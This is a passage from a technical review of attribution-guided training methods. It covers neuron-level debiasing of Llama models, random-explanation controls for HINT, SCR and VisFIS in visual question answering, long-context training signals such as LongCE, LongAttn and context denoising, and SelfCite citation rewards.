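| Llama-3.1, nationality | 68.4 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1, profession | 77.0 | 67.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1, religion | 56.9 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2, gender | 82.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 |
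| Llama-3.2, nationality | 66.3 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.2, profession | 70.9 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2, religion | 57.9 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

The preference for stereotypes fell in every case, though it remained strong for gender. The models' preference for meaningful completions over irrelevant ones dropped by less than three points. An older neuron method brought Llama-3.2's preference for gender stereotypes to 44.7%, but its preference for meaningful completions fell from 97.7% to 66.4%, so part of the apparent fairness came from damaging the model.

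BBQ contains questions about people from different groups. For ambiguous questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, while for clear ones the text contains the answer. WinoBias tests whether a model picks the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation. The gap is the difference in probability between the stereotypical pronoun and the opposite one.

| Model | Method | BBQ, ambiguous | BBQ, clear | WinoBias gap |
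|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Unmodified | 54.5 | 91.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | Instruction to be fair | 75.1 | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | Forward | 66.5 | 88.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Backward | 74.5 | 89.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | Unmodified | 59.0 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | Instruction to be fair | 82.8 | 69.0 | 92.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | Forward | 68.8 | 81.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | Backward | 68.1 | 80.0 | 3.0 |

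On BBQ, adding an instruction to be fair improved answers to ambiguous questions more than either neuron method did, but lowered Llama-3.2's score on clear questions by over 15 points. On WinoBias, the neuron methods worked far better than the instruction.

This approach intervenes on the model's neurons instead of using attributions as a training signal. The attributions never enter a loss and the model's weights stay the same, so no optimiser can learn to produce low attributions while preserving the bias. However, the rest of the model cannot adapt to the fixed neurons, which keep the same value even in prompts where a person's gender or religion is relevant.

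Lin and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons mattered. On StereoSet with Llama-3.1, they fixed the same number of randomly chosen neurons, 50 times for each topic. The forward method came closer to the ideal of 50% than the random choices did on all four topics. It reduced the preference for meaningful completions relative to the random choices only for profession, and only slightly. None of the penalty studies by Liu and Avci, Kennedy and colleagues or Wang and colleagues includes the equivalent test, a training run that penalises randomly chosen words.

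## Controls that replace the explanation with a random one

An attribution loss gives the model information about which features matter, but it also disturbs the weights regardless of what that information is. If the guided model does better, either effect could be the cause. A random-explanation control separates them by repeating the same training run with random explanations. If the gain remains, the content of the explanations did not produce it.

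The best-known use of this control is in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020). In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph. Two methods had raised accuracy on a difficult test by training models to rely on the image regions that people found relevant. Shrestha and colleagues got the same gains when they trained models to rely on random regions instead.

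### A test with different answer frequencies

Models can answer many visual question answering (VQA) questions without the image. In one common dataset, the answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport" is "tennis". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that on VQA v2, a model given only the question scored 43.0%, while a widely used model also given the image scored 52.0%.

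The VQA-CP tests ("changing priors") were designed to expose this shortcut. Questions that share both their opening words and their answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white", form a group, and each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. The training set still covers nearly all the words and answers in the test set. On VQA-CPv2, the version made from VQA v2, accuracy fell to 16.0% for the question-only model and 25.0% for the model with access to the image.

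Under the grouping rule, if yes/no questions with a certain opening and the answer "no" go into the training set, the yes/no questions with that opening left for the test mostly have the answer "yes". A model can therefore improve its score by relying less on how often each answer appeared in training, even if it uses the image no more than before.

### HINT and SCR

Both methods start with UpDn, a model that detects objects in the photograph and represents each one as a vector $v_r$. The attribution of region $r$ is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score $f_a$ over the entries of that vector:

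$$\alpha_r = \sum_d \frac{\partial f_a}{\partial v_{rd}}$$

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, compared these attributions with maps of human attention. The maps came from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. HINT adds a loss for every pair of regions that the model and the human map rank in opposite orders:

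$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\,\in\,\text{misranked}} \lvert \alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r \rvert + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Applying a ranking loss to the model's gradients, with human maps for about 6% of the data, raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to the model's attention weights left it almost unchanged at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to faithfulness, since the rank correlation with occlusion scores was 0.48 for gradients and 0.10 for attention. But both runs used the human maps, so comparing them cannot show whether the maps mattered.

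*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduces self-critical reasoning (SCR), which needs only a set of probably relevant objects instead of a full ranking. One loss makes the correct answer at least as sensitive to some object in this set as to any object outside it. A second loss applies when the model prefers a wrong answer. If a man is eating a banana but the model answers "hot dog", this loss reduces the banana region's influence on "hot dog" relative to its influence on "banana".

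Wu and Mooney reached 49.5% with objects taken from written human explanations and 49.1% with human attention maps. They still reached 48.5% with objects named in the question or answer, which requires no extra annotation.

### The same gain from meaningless cues

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with HINT and with SCR, using four kinds of cue for each. The human cues were attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR. For the irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the least relevant region became the most important. The two kinds of random cue were numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch (one pass through the training data).

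The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. VQAv2 is the ordinary dataset, where answer frequencies are similar in training and testing.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training set | VQA-CPv2, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
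| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| No explanations, answers pushed towards zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the type of cue changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. These differences were not statistically significant for either method, but all versions differed significantly from the baseline.

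Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points with both methods, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell by 3 to 5 points. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQAv2, from 62.9% to 63.4%, but in that experiment they applied the ordinary task loss to the whole training set, including questions without human maps. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with cues, as in the VQA-CPv2 runs, VQAv2 accuracy fell steadily during training.

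### Why random cues can help

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra losses make the model partly forget the answer frequencies in the training set. Results by question type support this. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and fixed random cues raised it to 66.9%. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, accuracy stayed close to the baseline's 47.2%. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a weaker tendency to answer "no" would produce this pattern.

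To test the idea, they designed a loss that involves neither explanations nor attributions:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for UpDn, a model that gives every possible answer its own probability $p$. The second term pushes all these probabilities towards zero, including the correct answer's. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave the 48.9% in the table, which is higher than the result for HINT with human cues.

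It is not obvious why this works. For an answer that is correct a fraction $t$ of the time, the combined loss is lowest at $p = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, reaching that minimum would halve every probability and leave the model's most probable answer unchanged. The gain must therefore come from the uneven changes that brief fine-tuning makes to the model, not from reaching the minimum.

With random cues, HINT penalises differences between the gradient-based attributions of different regions. Suppose two regions have attributions of 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.4 if the cues rank the second region higher and 0 otherwise, so with random cues it averages 0.2. Training can lower this average only by bringing the two attributions closer together. A model with equal attributions for all regions has zero loss under any ranking, including the human one.

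This partly fits Quintin's suggestion, in an Alignment Forum commentary, that random cues work by keeping the model's input gradients small and its behaviour smooth. But smaller gradients with respect to the image would not by themselves make a model rely less on the question, so the suggestion does not explain the yes/no results.

### What the human cues did change

Human cues did improve one measure of grounding, or reliance on the relevant part of the image. For each question a model answered correctly, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant regions. With human cues, it was for 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR. Both rates were higher than with irrelevant or random cues, but most correct answers still failed the check.

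HINT also raised the rank correlation with the human scores, from 0.01 for the baseline to 0.10 with human cues and about 0.05 with random ones. For SCR, the correlation was slightly higher with irrelevant cues (0.06) than with human cues (0.03).

Some of the accuracy results also favour human cues. HINT lost 3.1 points on VQAv2 with human cues but about 5 with random ones. With SCR, accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers was 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. Human cues beat the baseline by only 0.8 points on these questions, so most of the difference came from random cues lowering accuracy. Random cues gave higher accuracy on yes/no questions, so the overall scores were equal.

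If a shortcut predicts 95% of the training labels and the legitimate features predict 90%, a model that stops using the shortcut should lose training accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a properly grounded model should improve on both the training set and the test set. The equal results with human and meaningless cues are much better evidence against HINT and SCR than the fall in training accuracy.

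VQA-CPv2 scores are also a limited measure of grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) sorted UpDn's answers on this test by whether they were correct and whether they depended on the relevant objects. The model answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. A method could therefore improve grounding without changing the score much, or raise the score without improving grounding.

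### When real explanations beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism of HINT and SCR but showed that a different combination of losses could benefit from human explanations. Their method, also called VisFIS, adds four objectives to the task loss:

- Sufficiency trains the model to give the correct answer when it sees only the important regions. The others are replaced by a vector of −1s.
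- Uncertainty trains it to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it sees only unimportant regions.
- Invariance is an attribution penalty on unimportant regions.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the model's attributions and the human importance scores.

Only invariance and alignment use attributions. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the same human annotations to alter the input.

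The VisFIS experiments used CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and two photograph datasets, GQA and VQA-HAT. Each dataset has an ordinary test set and a shifted one with different answer frequencies. The shift is milder than in VQA-CP because most question groups appear on both sides of the split, in proportions of 80 to 20. The baseline without explanations was a model trained to answer correctly while regions chosen at random each time were hidden. Each table cell gives UpDn's accuracy on the ordinary test set, then on the shifted one.

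| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random explanations | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

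VisFIS improved accuracy on both kinds of test, and the gain disappeared when random explanations replaced the real ones. HINT and SCR did not reliably beat the baselines here, which supports the view that their earlier success depended on the design of VQA-CPv2.

Training with random explanations gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, so comparing VisFIS with its random version exaggerates the value of real explanations. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, VisFIS scores 10.5 points higher than its random version but only 4.7 points higher than random hiding. The 4.7-point gap is the better estimate of what the human annotations added.

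The size of the gain also depends on how the data are split. Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI, and VisFIS beat ordinary training on the shifted tests by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. The gain on the original split, which is the main result, was 7.0 points.

### Which objectives used the explanations

Ying and colleagues also randomised the explanations for one objective at a time and kept the real ones for the other three. The table shows accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, where ordinary training scored 36.8% and the full method 43.8%.

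| Objective | This objective alone, real explanations | Full method, this objective randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |

Randomising the sufficiency objective did the most damage. The same random regions stayed hidden throughout training, so the model often had to produce the right answer without the evidence for it. In the random-hiding baseline, the hidden regions changed each time, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A random control can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether the random choices stay fixed.

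The attribution penalty performed just as well with random masks (44.2%) as with human masks (43.8%). This result provides no evidence that the model learned from the human masks through the penalty, although it may have learned from them through the other objectives. Alignment, which also uses attributions, did depend on the real scores, and performance dropped 4.2 points when random ones replaced them. Part of that drop may reflect harm from the random targets, because combining only sufficiency and uncertainty gave 41.5%.

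Ying and colleagues suggest that supervision helps when explanations are both plausible and faithful. Across 4 million predictions, the model was right about 90% of the time when its attributions were faithful and closely matched human annotations. When they were faithful but matched the annotations poorly, it was right about 12.5% of the time. When they were unfaithful, agreement with the annotations was almost unrelated to accuracy.

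This correlation across predictions does not show that training for agreement causes the improvement. Average agreement with human annotations was lower for VisFIS (a rank correlation of 0.23) than for ordinary training (0.29).

### The control in recent studies

Neither Wang et al. (2025) nor Chen et al. (2025) ran a control with random explanations, so general regularisation could account for part of their gains. Lin et al. (2026) compared their chosen neurons with random ones, but without training the model. For long-context training that switches off retrieval heads, the corresponding control would switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

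### Tests for an attribution-guided fix

These cases suggest several tests for a fix such as the penalty on the word "Muslim" in a toxicity classifier. Each test rules out a different explanation for an apparent success.

Training with random explanations tests whether any loss of the same form would have worked. The developer could penalise randomly chosen words instead of group names, matching their number and frequency so that the penalty applies equally often. The random words can stay fixed or change during training. It is worth trying both and comparing each with training without a penalty, because a random penalty that harms the model can otherwise make real explanations look better than they are.

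A random ranking agrees with the human one on about half of all pairs, so it still contains some correct guidance. Inverting the human ranking removes this overlap. For the classifier, this would mean penalising the openly abusive words and leaving the group names alone. If this works as well as the human explanation, the classifier is not learning from which words are penalised. To test the attribution method itself, Quintin proposes penalising all the features that the task requires and checking whether accuracy falls. If it stays high, the model has learned to use those features while their attributions stay low.

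To rule out a general benefit from fitting the training data less closely, the developer can compare the penalty with an equally strong regulariser that doesn't use explanations, such as weight decay, early stopping or the loss that pushes all answers towards zero. The two could count as equally strong if they lower training accuracy by the same amount. The developer should put equal effort into tuning both, since a poorly tuned regulariser is easy to beat.

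Reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy helps detect a fix that raises the test score only by weakening the model, because weaker models happen to do better on that test. Some drop in training accuracy is reasonable when a model gives up a shortcut, so the developer should compare it with the drop in the random control. Testing on ordinary data, such as VQAv2, shows how much accuracy the model would lose from the fix if the old pattern continued after deployment.

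A behavioural test rules out the possibility that the attribution scores changed but what the model uses did not. For the toxicity classifier, the test could swap the group name for another. Reich and Schultz built a comparable test for images. They changed the object that determines the answer, for example from a cat to a dog, and kept the question the same. UpDn scored only 16.3% on the altered examples, and fewer than 4% of its answers were correct but badly grounded.

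The behavioural test should differ from what the model practised in training. Ying and colleagues measured accuracy when models saw only the important regions. Training with random regions hidden raised this accuracy from 48.8% to 73.6%, close to the 76.9% reached with human explanations. Much of that improvement probably came from practice with hidden regions. Their measures of correct reasoning also predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than ordinary accuracy did.

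Comparing against a method that uses the same annotations but less compute can show whether the attributions were necessary. For a penalty on group names, that method might be deleting the names or using counterfactual data augmentation. In the VisFIS experiments, the sufficiency objective alone reached 40.9% without computing any attributions, and the alignment objective, which uses them, reached 41.6%. The human annotations were useful in both cases, but attribution added at most 0.7 points over hiding regions.

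Finally, repeating the comparison with several random seeds helps show whether a gain came from a lucky run. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gain of 2 points would be unconvincing. Changing the seed does not show how much the result depends on the data split, so the developer should also repeat the comparison on new splits where possible.

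## Long-context training with token-level signals

Nearby text is enough to predict most tokens in a document, so ordinary next-token training teaches a model little about using distant text. Suppose a contract sets a late fee of 4% on page 2 and repeats "the late fee of 4%" on page 60. On page 60, the model can predict "fee" and "of" from the words just before them, and only the "4" requires page 2. The training loss weights all tokens equally, so a model that didn't use distant text would have a higher loss on very few of them.

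In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with LongEval, a benchmark in which the model must find the number stored in a named line of a long list. They computed perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, separately for the number and for the standard words around it. As the prompts grew longer, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it.

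### Measuring the gain from distant text

Context ablation finds the tokens that need distant text. The program computes each token's probability twice, once given everything before it and once given only the last $K$ tokens, and takes the difference of the logarithms:

$$g(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \log P(x_i \mid x_{i-K},\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the "4" on page 60 has probability 0.05 given only the last paragraph and 0.60 given the whole contract, its gain is $\ln(0.60/0.05) = \ln 12 \approx 2.5$. If the probability of "of" rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, its gain is about 0.01.

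On LongEval, most answer tokens had gains above 2 and most other tokens had gains below 0.5. A classifier that used only the gain distinguished answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy. Some of its errors were tokens that the model predicted badly even with the full context. For example, a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a gain of 2.3, but the token is still very unlikely. Fang and colleagues therefore also required a reasonably high probability given the full context, which raised accuracy to 98.2%. In a collection of government reports, most tokens had gains below 0.5 and fewer than 10% had gains above 2.

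Distant text can help many tokens slightly while only a few depend on it. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that, in almost all of its settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the context doubled in length. But that count includes tokens whose probability rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, a log-probability gain of 0.02.

### Weighting the loss by the gain

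Fang and colleagues use the gain to weight the training loss. Their LongCE loss multiplies each token's ordinary loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a limit of 5:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min\!\left(\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{full context})}{P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})},\, 5\right)\log P(x_i \mid \text{full context})$$

The "4" has a ratio of 12, so its weight is capped at 5, while "of" has a weight of about 1. If 50 tokens in 1,000 reach the cap and the rest have a weight of 1, those 50 tokens' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 21%.

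Training alternates between estimating the weights and updating the model, so each weight should be held constant during the update. If a program differentiated through the weight by mistake, the optimiser could make a hard but important token even less likely. This is because, when the weight is below its limit, the loss is proportional to $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability given the full context, and this loss shrinks as $p$ falls from 0.37 towards zero.

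LongCE drops the requirement that the model predict the token reasonably well with the full context, so a token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 also gets a weight of 5. A token that is hard to predict with either context gets a weight near 1 only when the two probabilities are similar, though Fang and colleagues state this without the condition.

LongCE also estimates the weights with the model being trained, so it can only strengthen dependencies that the model has already begun to use. If the model doesn't use page 2, it gives the "4" the same low probability with or without that page, and the token gets no extra weight.

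Fang and colleagues compared LongCE with the ordinary loss while extending models to 32,000 tokens, with $K = 4{,}096$. LongBench covers tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and RULER has synthetic tasks, many of them needle tests. Each cell shows two scores after 200 steps, first for the ordinary loss and then for LongCE.

| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
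|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, position interpolation | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, scientific papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

Position interpolation scales down the position numbers of a long text to fit the range the model was trained on. The other rows use a different method to adjust the position encoding.

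LongCE improved both retrieval and perplexity, although the gains vary a lot. Every LongEval score in the study is a multiple of 2, which suggests that the test used 50 prompts. If so, the gain from 14 to 16 is one extra correct answer, while the gain from 24 to 46 is eleven.

Computing the second probability adds about 80% overhead to training, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps favours LongCE. A fairer comparison is 100 steps of LongCE against 200 ordinary steps. LongCE still scores higher on all three benchmarks in four of the five settings. In the fifth, which uses position interpolation, it scores higher only on LongEval. Fang and colleagues report that a different choice of context lengths reduces the overhead to 36% with almost no loss in performance.

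A later comparison suggests that LongCE helps most when a model is learning to handle longer contexts. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. On RULER at full length, the model scored 13.8 after training with the ordinary loss and 71.5 after training with LongCE. But Llama-3.1-8B, which already handles 128,000 tokens, scored 82.0 before further training, 80.9 after training with the ordinary loss and 81.8 after training with LongCE.

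Another way to score tokens is to compare the confidence of a long-context model with that of a separate short-context model, as Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) do in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*. They find that unequal weights help on long-context tasks, and that the short-context model can be much smaller than the model being trained. *RWKV-X* (2025) uses LongCE to continue training a hybrid model on a billion tokens.

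Fang et al. and Tang et al. compare LongCE with uniform weights. Randomly shuffling LongCE's weights among the tokens would provide a further control.

### Choosing documents by distant attention

A developer can also look for long-range dependence before training and keep only the documents that have it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, score documents by the attention weights of an existing model. They cut books, code and scientific papers into pieces of $L = 32{,}768$ tokens, run each piece through the first layer of Llama-3.1, and add up the attention between tokens at least $k = 8{,}192$ positions apart:

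$$DS = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=k+1}^{L}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n-k} M_{i,n}$$

Here $M_{i,n}$ is the attention that token $n$ gives to token $i$. For the token at position 20,000, the inner sum covers the first 11,808 positions. The final score is $DS$ minus half the variance of these distant attention weights, after both are put on a common scale. Subtracting the variance stops a few tokens with very high attention from dominating the score.

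This is a crude measure of dependence. In the first layer, no token's vector contains information from other words, so the attention reflects only word identity and position. It might connect two mentions of "late fee", but it cannot link them to "the charge described above". A layer that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would give any document a $DS$ of about 0.40 with almost no variance. A "4" that attends strongly to one number on page 2 raises the variance and lowers the score, even though retrieval depends on this pattern.

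LongAttn still selected useful documents. Wu and colleagues extended Llama-3's context window to 32,000 tokens by training on documents chosen at random, by LongAttn, or by ProLong, an earlier method based on the relative perplexity of text segments. The table shows average scores on eight needle-in-a-haystack tests from RULER.

| Training tokens | Random | ProLong | LongAttn, 8B model | LongAttn, 70B model |
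|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 74.0 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| 5 billion | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| 10 billion | 79.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 20 billion | 81.8 | – | – | – |

With 5 billion tokens, both versions of LongAttn beat the control, which uses 20 billion tokens of random documents. Wu and colleagues write that LongAttn consistently outperforms both random documents and ProLong, but this holds only when the 70-billion-parameter model does the scoring. With the 8-billion-parameter model, LongAttn and ProLong are about equal.

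The gains came mainly from two tests with many similar needles in the text. With 5 billion tokens of training text, the 70B version raised the scores on these from 56.4 to 84.8 and from 11.8 to 46.8. But as the amount of training text grew, its score on the harder test went from 35.0 to 19.8 to 46.8 to 34.4, so a single score is not very reliable.

The advantage on needle tests only partly carried over to LongBench. With 5 billion tokens, random selection scored 24.5, ProLong 26.9, and LongAttn 27.5 with the smaller scoring model and 26.8 with the larger one. Wu and colleagues suggest that LongBench texts are too short to show the benefit of the documents that the larger model chose.

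LongAttn took 50 GPU hours to score the collection with the 8B model, compared with 600 for ProLong with the same model. With the 70B model, LongAttn took 100 GPU hours.

### Rewarding useful citations

Context ablation can also provide a reward. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite the sentences of a long document that support each statement in its answer. For a statement $r$, a document $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, the reward is

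$$R(E) = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

If a citation is good, the model assigns the statement a high probability given only the cited sentences and a low probability given the context without them. Suppose the statement "the late fee is 4%" has probability 0.50 given only the cited sentence and 0.05 given the contract without it. The reward is $\ln(0.50/0.05) \approx 2.3$. An irrelevant citation might give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60, for a reward of −2.5.

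The reward is an occlusion score for a group of sentences, plus a term for whether the group is sufficient. It can undervalue a correct citation when the context repeats the information. For example, if a contract states a fee twice, the model can still read the other sentence after the cited one is removed. Citing both sentences gives a higher reward. A model also gets little reward for citing a fact it already knows from earlier training.

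Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that can already write citations. For each statement, they sampled ten citations, discarded any that covered more than 384 tokens unless the text came from a single sentence, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 documents with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model. Each preferred answer contained the same statements as the rejected one but had better citations.

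This training could have taught the model just to cite more text, because the best citations were slightly longer than the originals. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers. With this correction, the F1 score for citations rose from 64.1 to 71.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Training on too many examples had a similar effect. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, F1 was 64.4 and citations averaged 195 tokens.

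Across five datasets, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so the test was independent of the reward.

The content of the reward seems to matter. Choosing the longest of the ten citations gave an F1 of 65.1 on HotpotQA, while choosing by reward gave 68.8. Training the model to prefer its original citations to randomly shifted ones lowered F1 to 41.6.

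SelfCite improved citation but left answer correctness almost unchanged, at 69.6 before training and 69.8 afterwards. This is unsurprising because the preferred and rejected answers made the same statements, so training did not reward correctness.

### Input gradients during fine-tuning

Tang and colleagues use input attribution during long-context fine-tuning, in a method called context denoising training. They first tried a score that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. They call it an integrated gradient score, though the formula in the paper contains no integral. Computing the score takes so much memory that eight 92-gigabyte GPUs could handle only 12,000 tokens, so they switched to the size of the gradient for each input embedding.

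Each training step has two parts:

1. The program freezes the model, computes the loss and backpropagates to the input embeddings. It labels a token as noise if its gradient is smaller than the average over all tokens.
2. It subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each noise token's embedding $e_i$, so that $e_i' = e_i - 0.00005\,\nabla_{e_i} L$. It then unfreezes the model and trains on the altered input with the ordinary loss.

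The method uses attribution to select and alter inputs, and adds no penalty or reward for it during training. Subtracting the gradient moves an embedding in the direction that lowers the loss, so the second step makes the supposedly irrelevant tokens slightly more useful for predicting the target, although Tang and colleagues describe it as removing noise. The size of the alteration is also puzzling, because the program changes only the tokens with the smallest gradients, and changes them very little.

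A small gradient does not show that a token is irrelevant, either. If the model wrongly ignores page 2 of the contract, the tokens there will have small gradients, and the program will label them as noise.

Context denoising still gives better results than ordinary training. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.1 with context denoising, 70.8 with LongCE and 70.4 with the ordinary loss. On LongBench-E, a set of real tasks at various lengths, the instruction-tuned version averaged 50.9 with context denoising and 48.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. About three quarters of that difference comes from the code tasks, where the score rose from 57.1 to 65.6. A control would alter the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

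SelfCite uses attribution as a reward for citations. A reward or penalty for long-context answers would instead have to make the answer itself depend more on the relevant passage. Training that contrasts a model with a copy whose retrieval heads are switched off has this goal, but it uses attribution to model components rather than input tokens.

### What one backward pass can measure

Jacobian Scopes, the method by Liu and colleagues, makes clear what the single backward pass behind a gradient score measures. Let $y$ be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of input token $t$. The influence of token $t$ is

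$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ describes how every entry of $y$ responds to every entry of $x_t$. For a model with 2,048 dimensions, computing it in full takes 2,048 backward passes. Choosing one direction $v$ in advance reduces this to one pass for the whole prompt. The score measures how far a small change to token $t$ could move $y$ in that direction.

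The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains. For one predicted word, $v$ is the vector the model uses to compute that word's logit. For the whole distribution over next words, Liu and colleagues set $v$ to the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most. They calculate this direction from the second-order behaviour of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after altering a token. They can't use the gradient of the divergence because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original input, so its gradient there is zero for every token. To explain the model's confidence, they use the direction of $y$ itself, because a longer $y$ makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

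The scores were tested by ablating input tokens in six language models on two datasets. The scores for the whole distribution and for confidence were significantly more faithful than those from established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Liu and colleagues present the scores as tools for interpretation, and their case studies do not involve training. Using a score as a penalty would require a second backward pass through the whole prompt. Each pass also gives scores for only one prediction, or one weighted sum of predictions, so scoring each token of a 50-token answer separately takes 50 passes.

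### When scores favour certain positions

Long-context training is meant to correct for the effects of distance, so an attribution method that favours certain positions could mislead it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such preferences with an unlearnable task. They generated random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences, with ten random seeds each, and recorded which token received the highest attribution in each of 1,000 test sequences.

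No position or token predicts the label, so the highest scores should fall evenly across the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured how uneven the spread was using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Each cell gives the distance for BERT, then for ModernBERT.

| Attribution | "table", "the" and full stops | Full stops and commas | 18 different punctuation marks |
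|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
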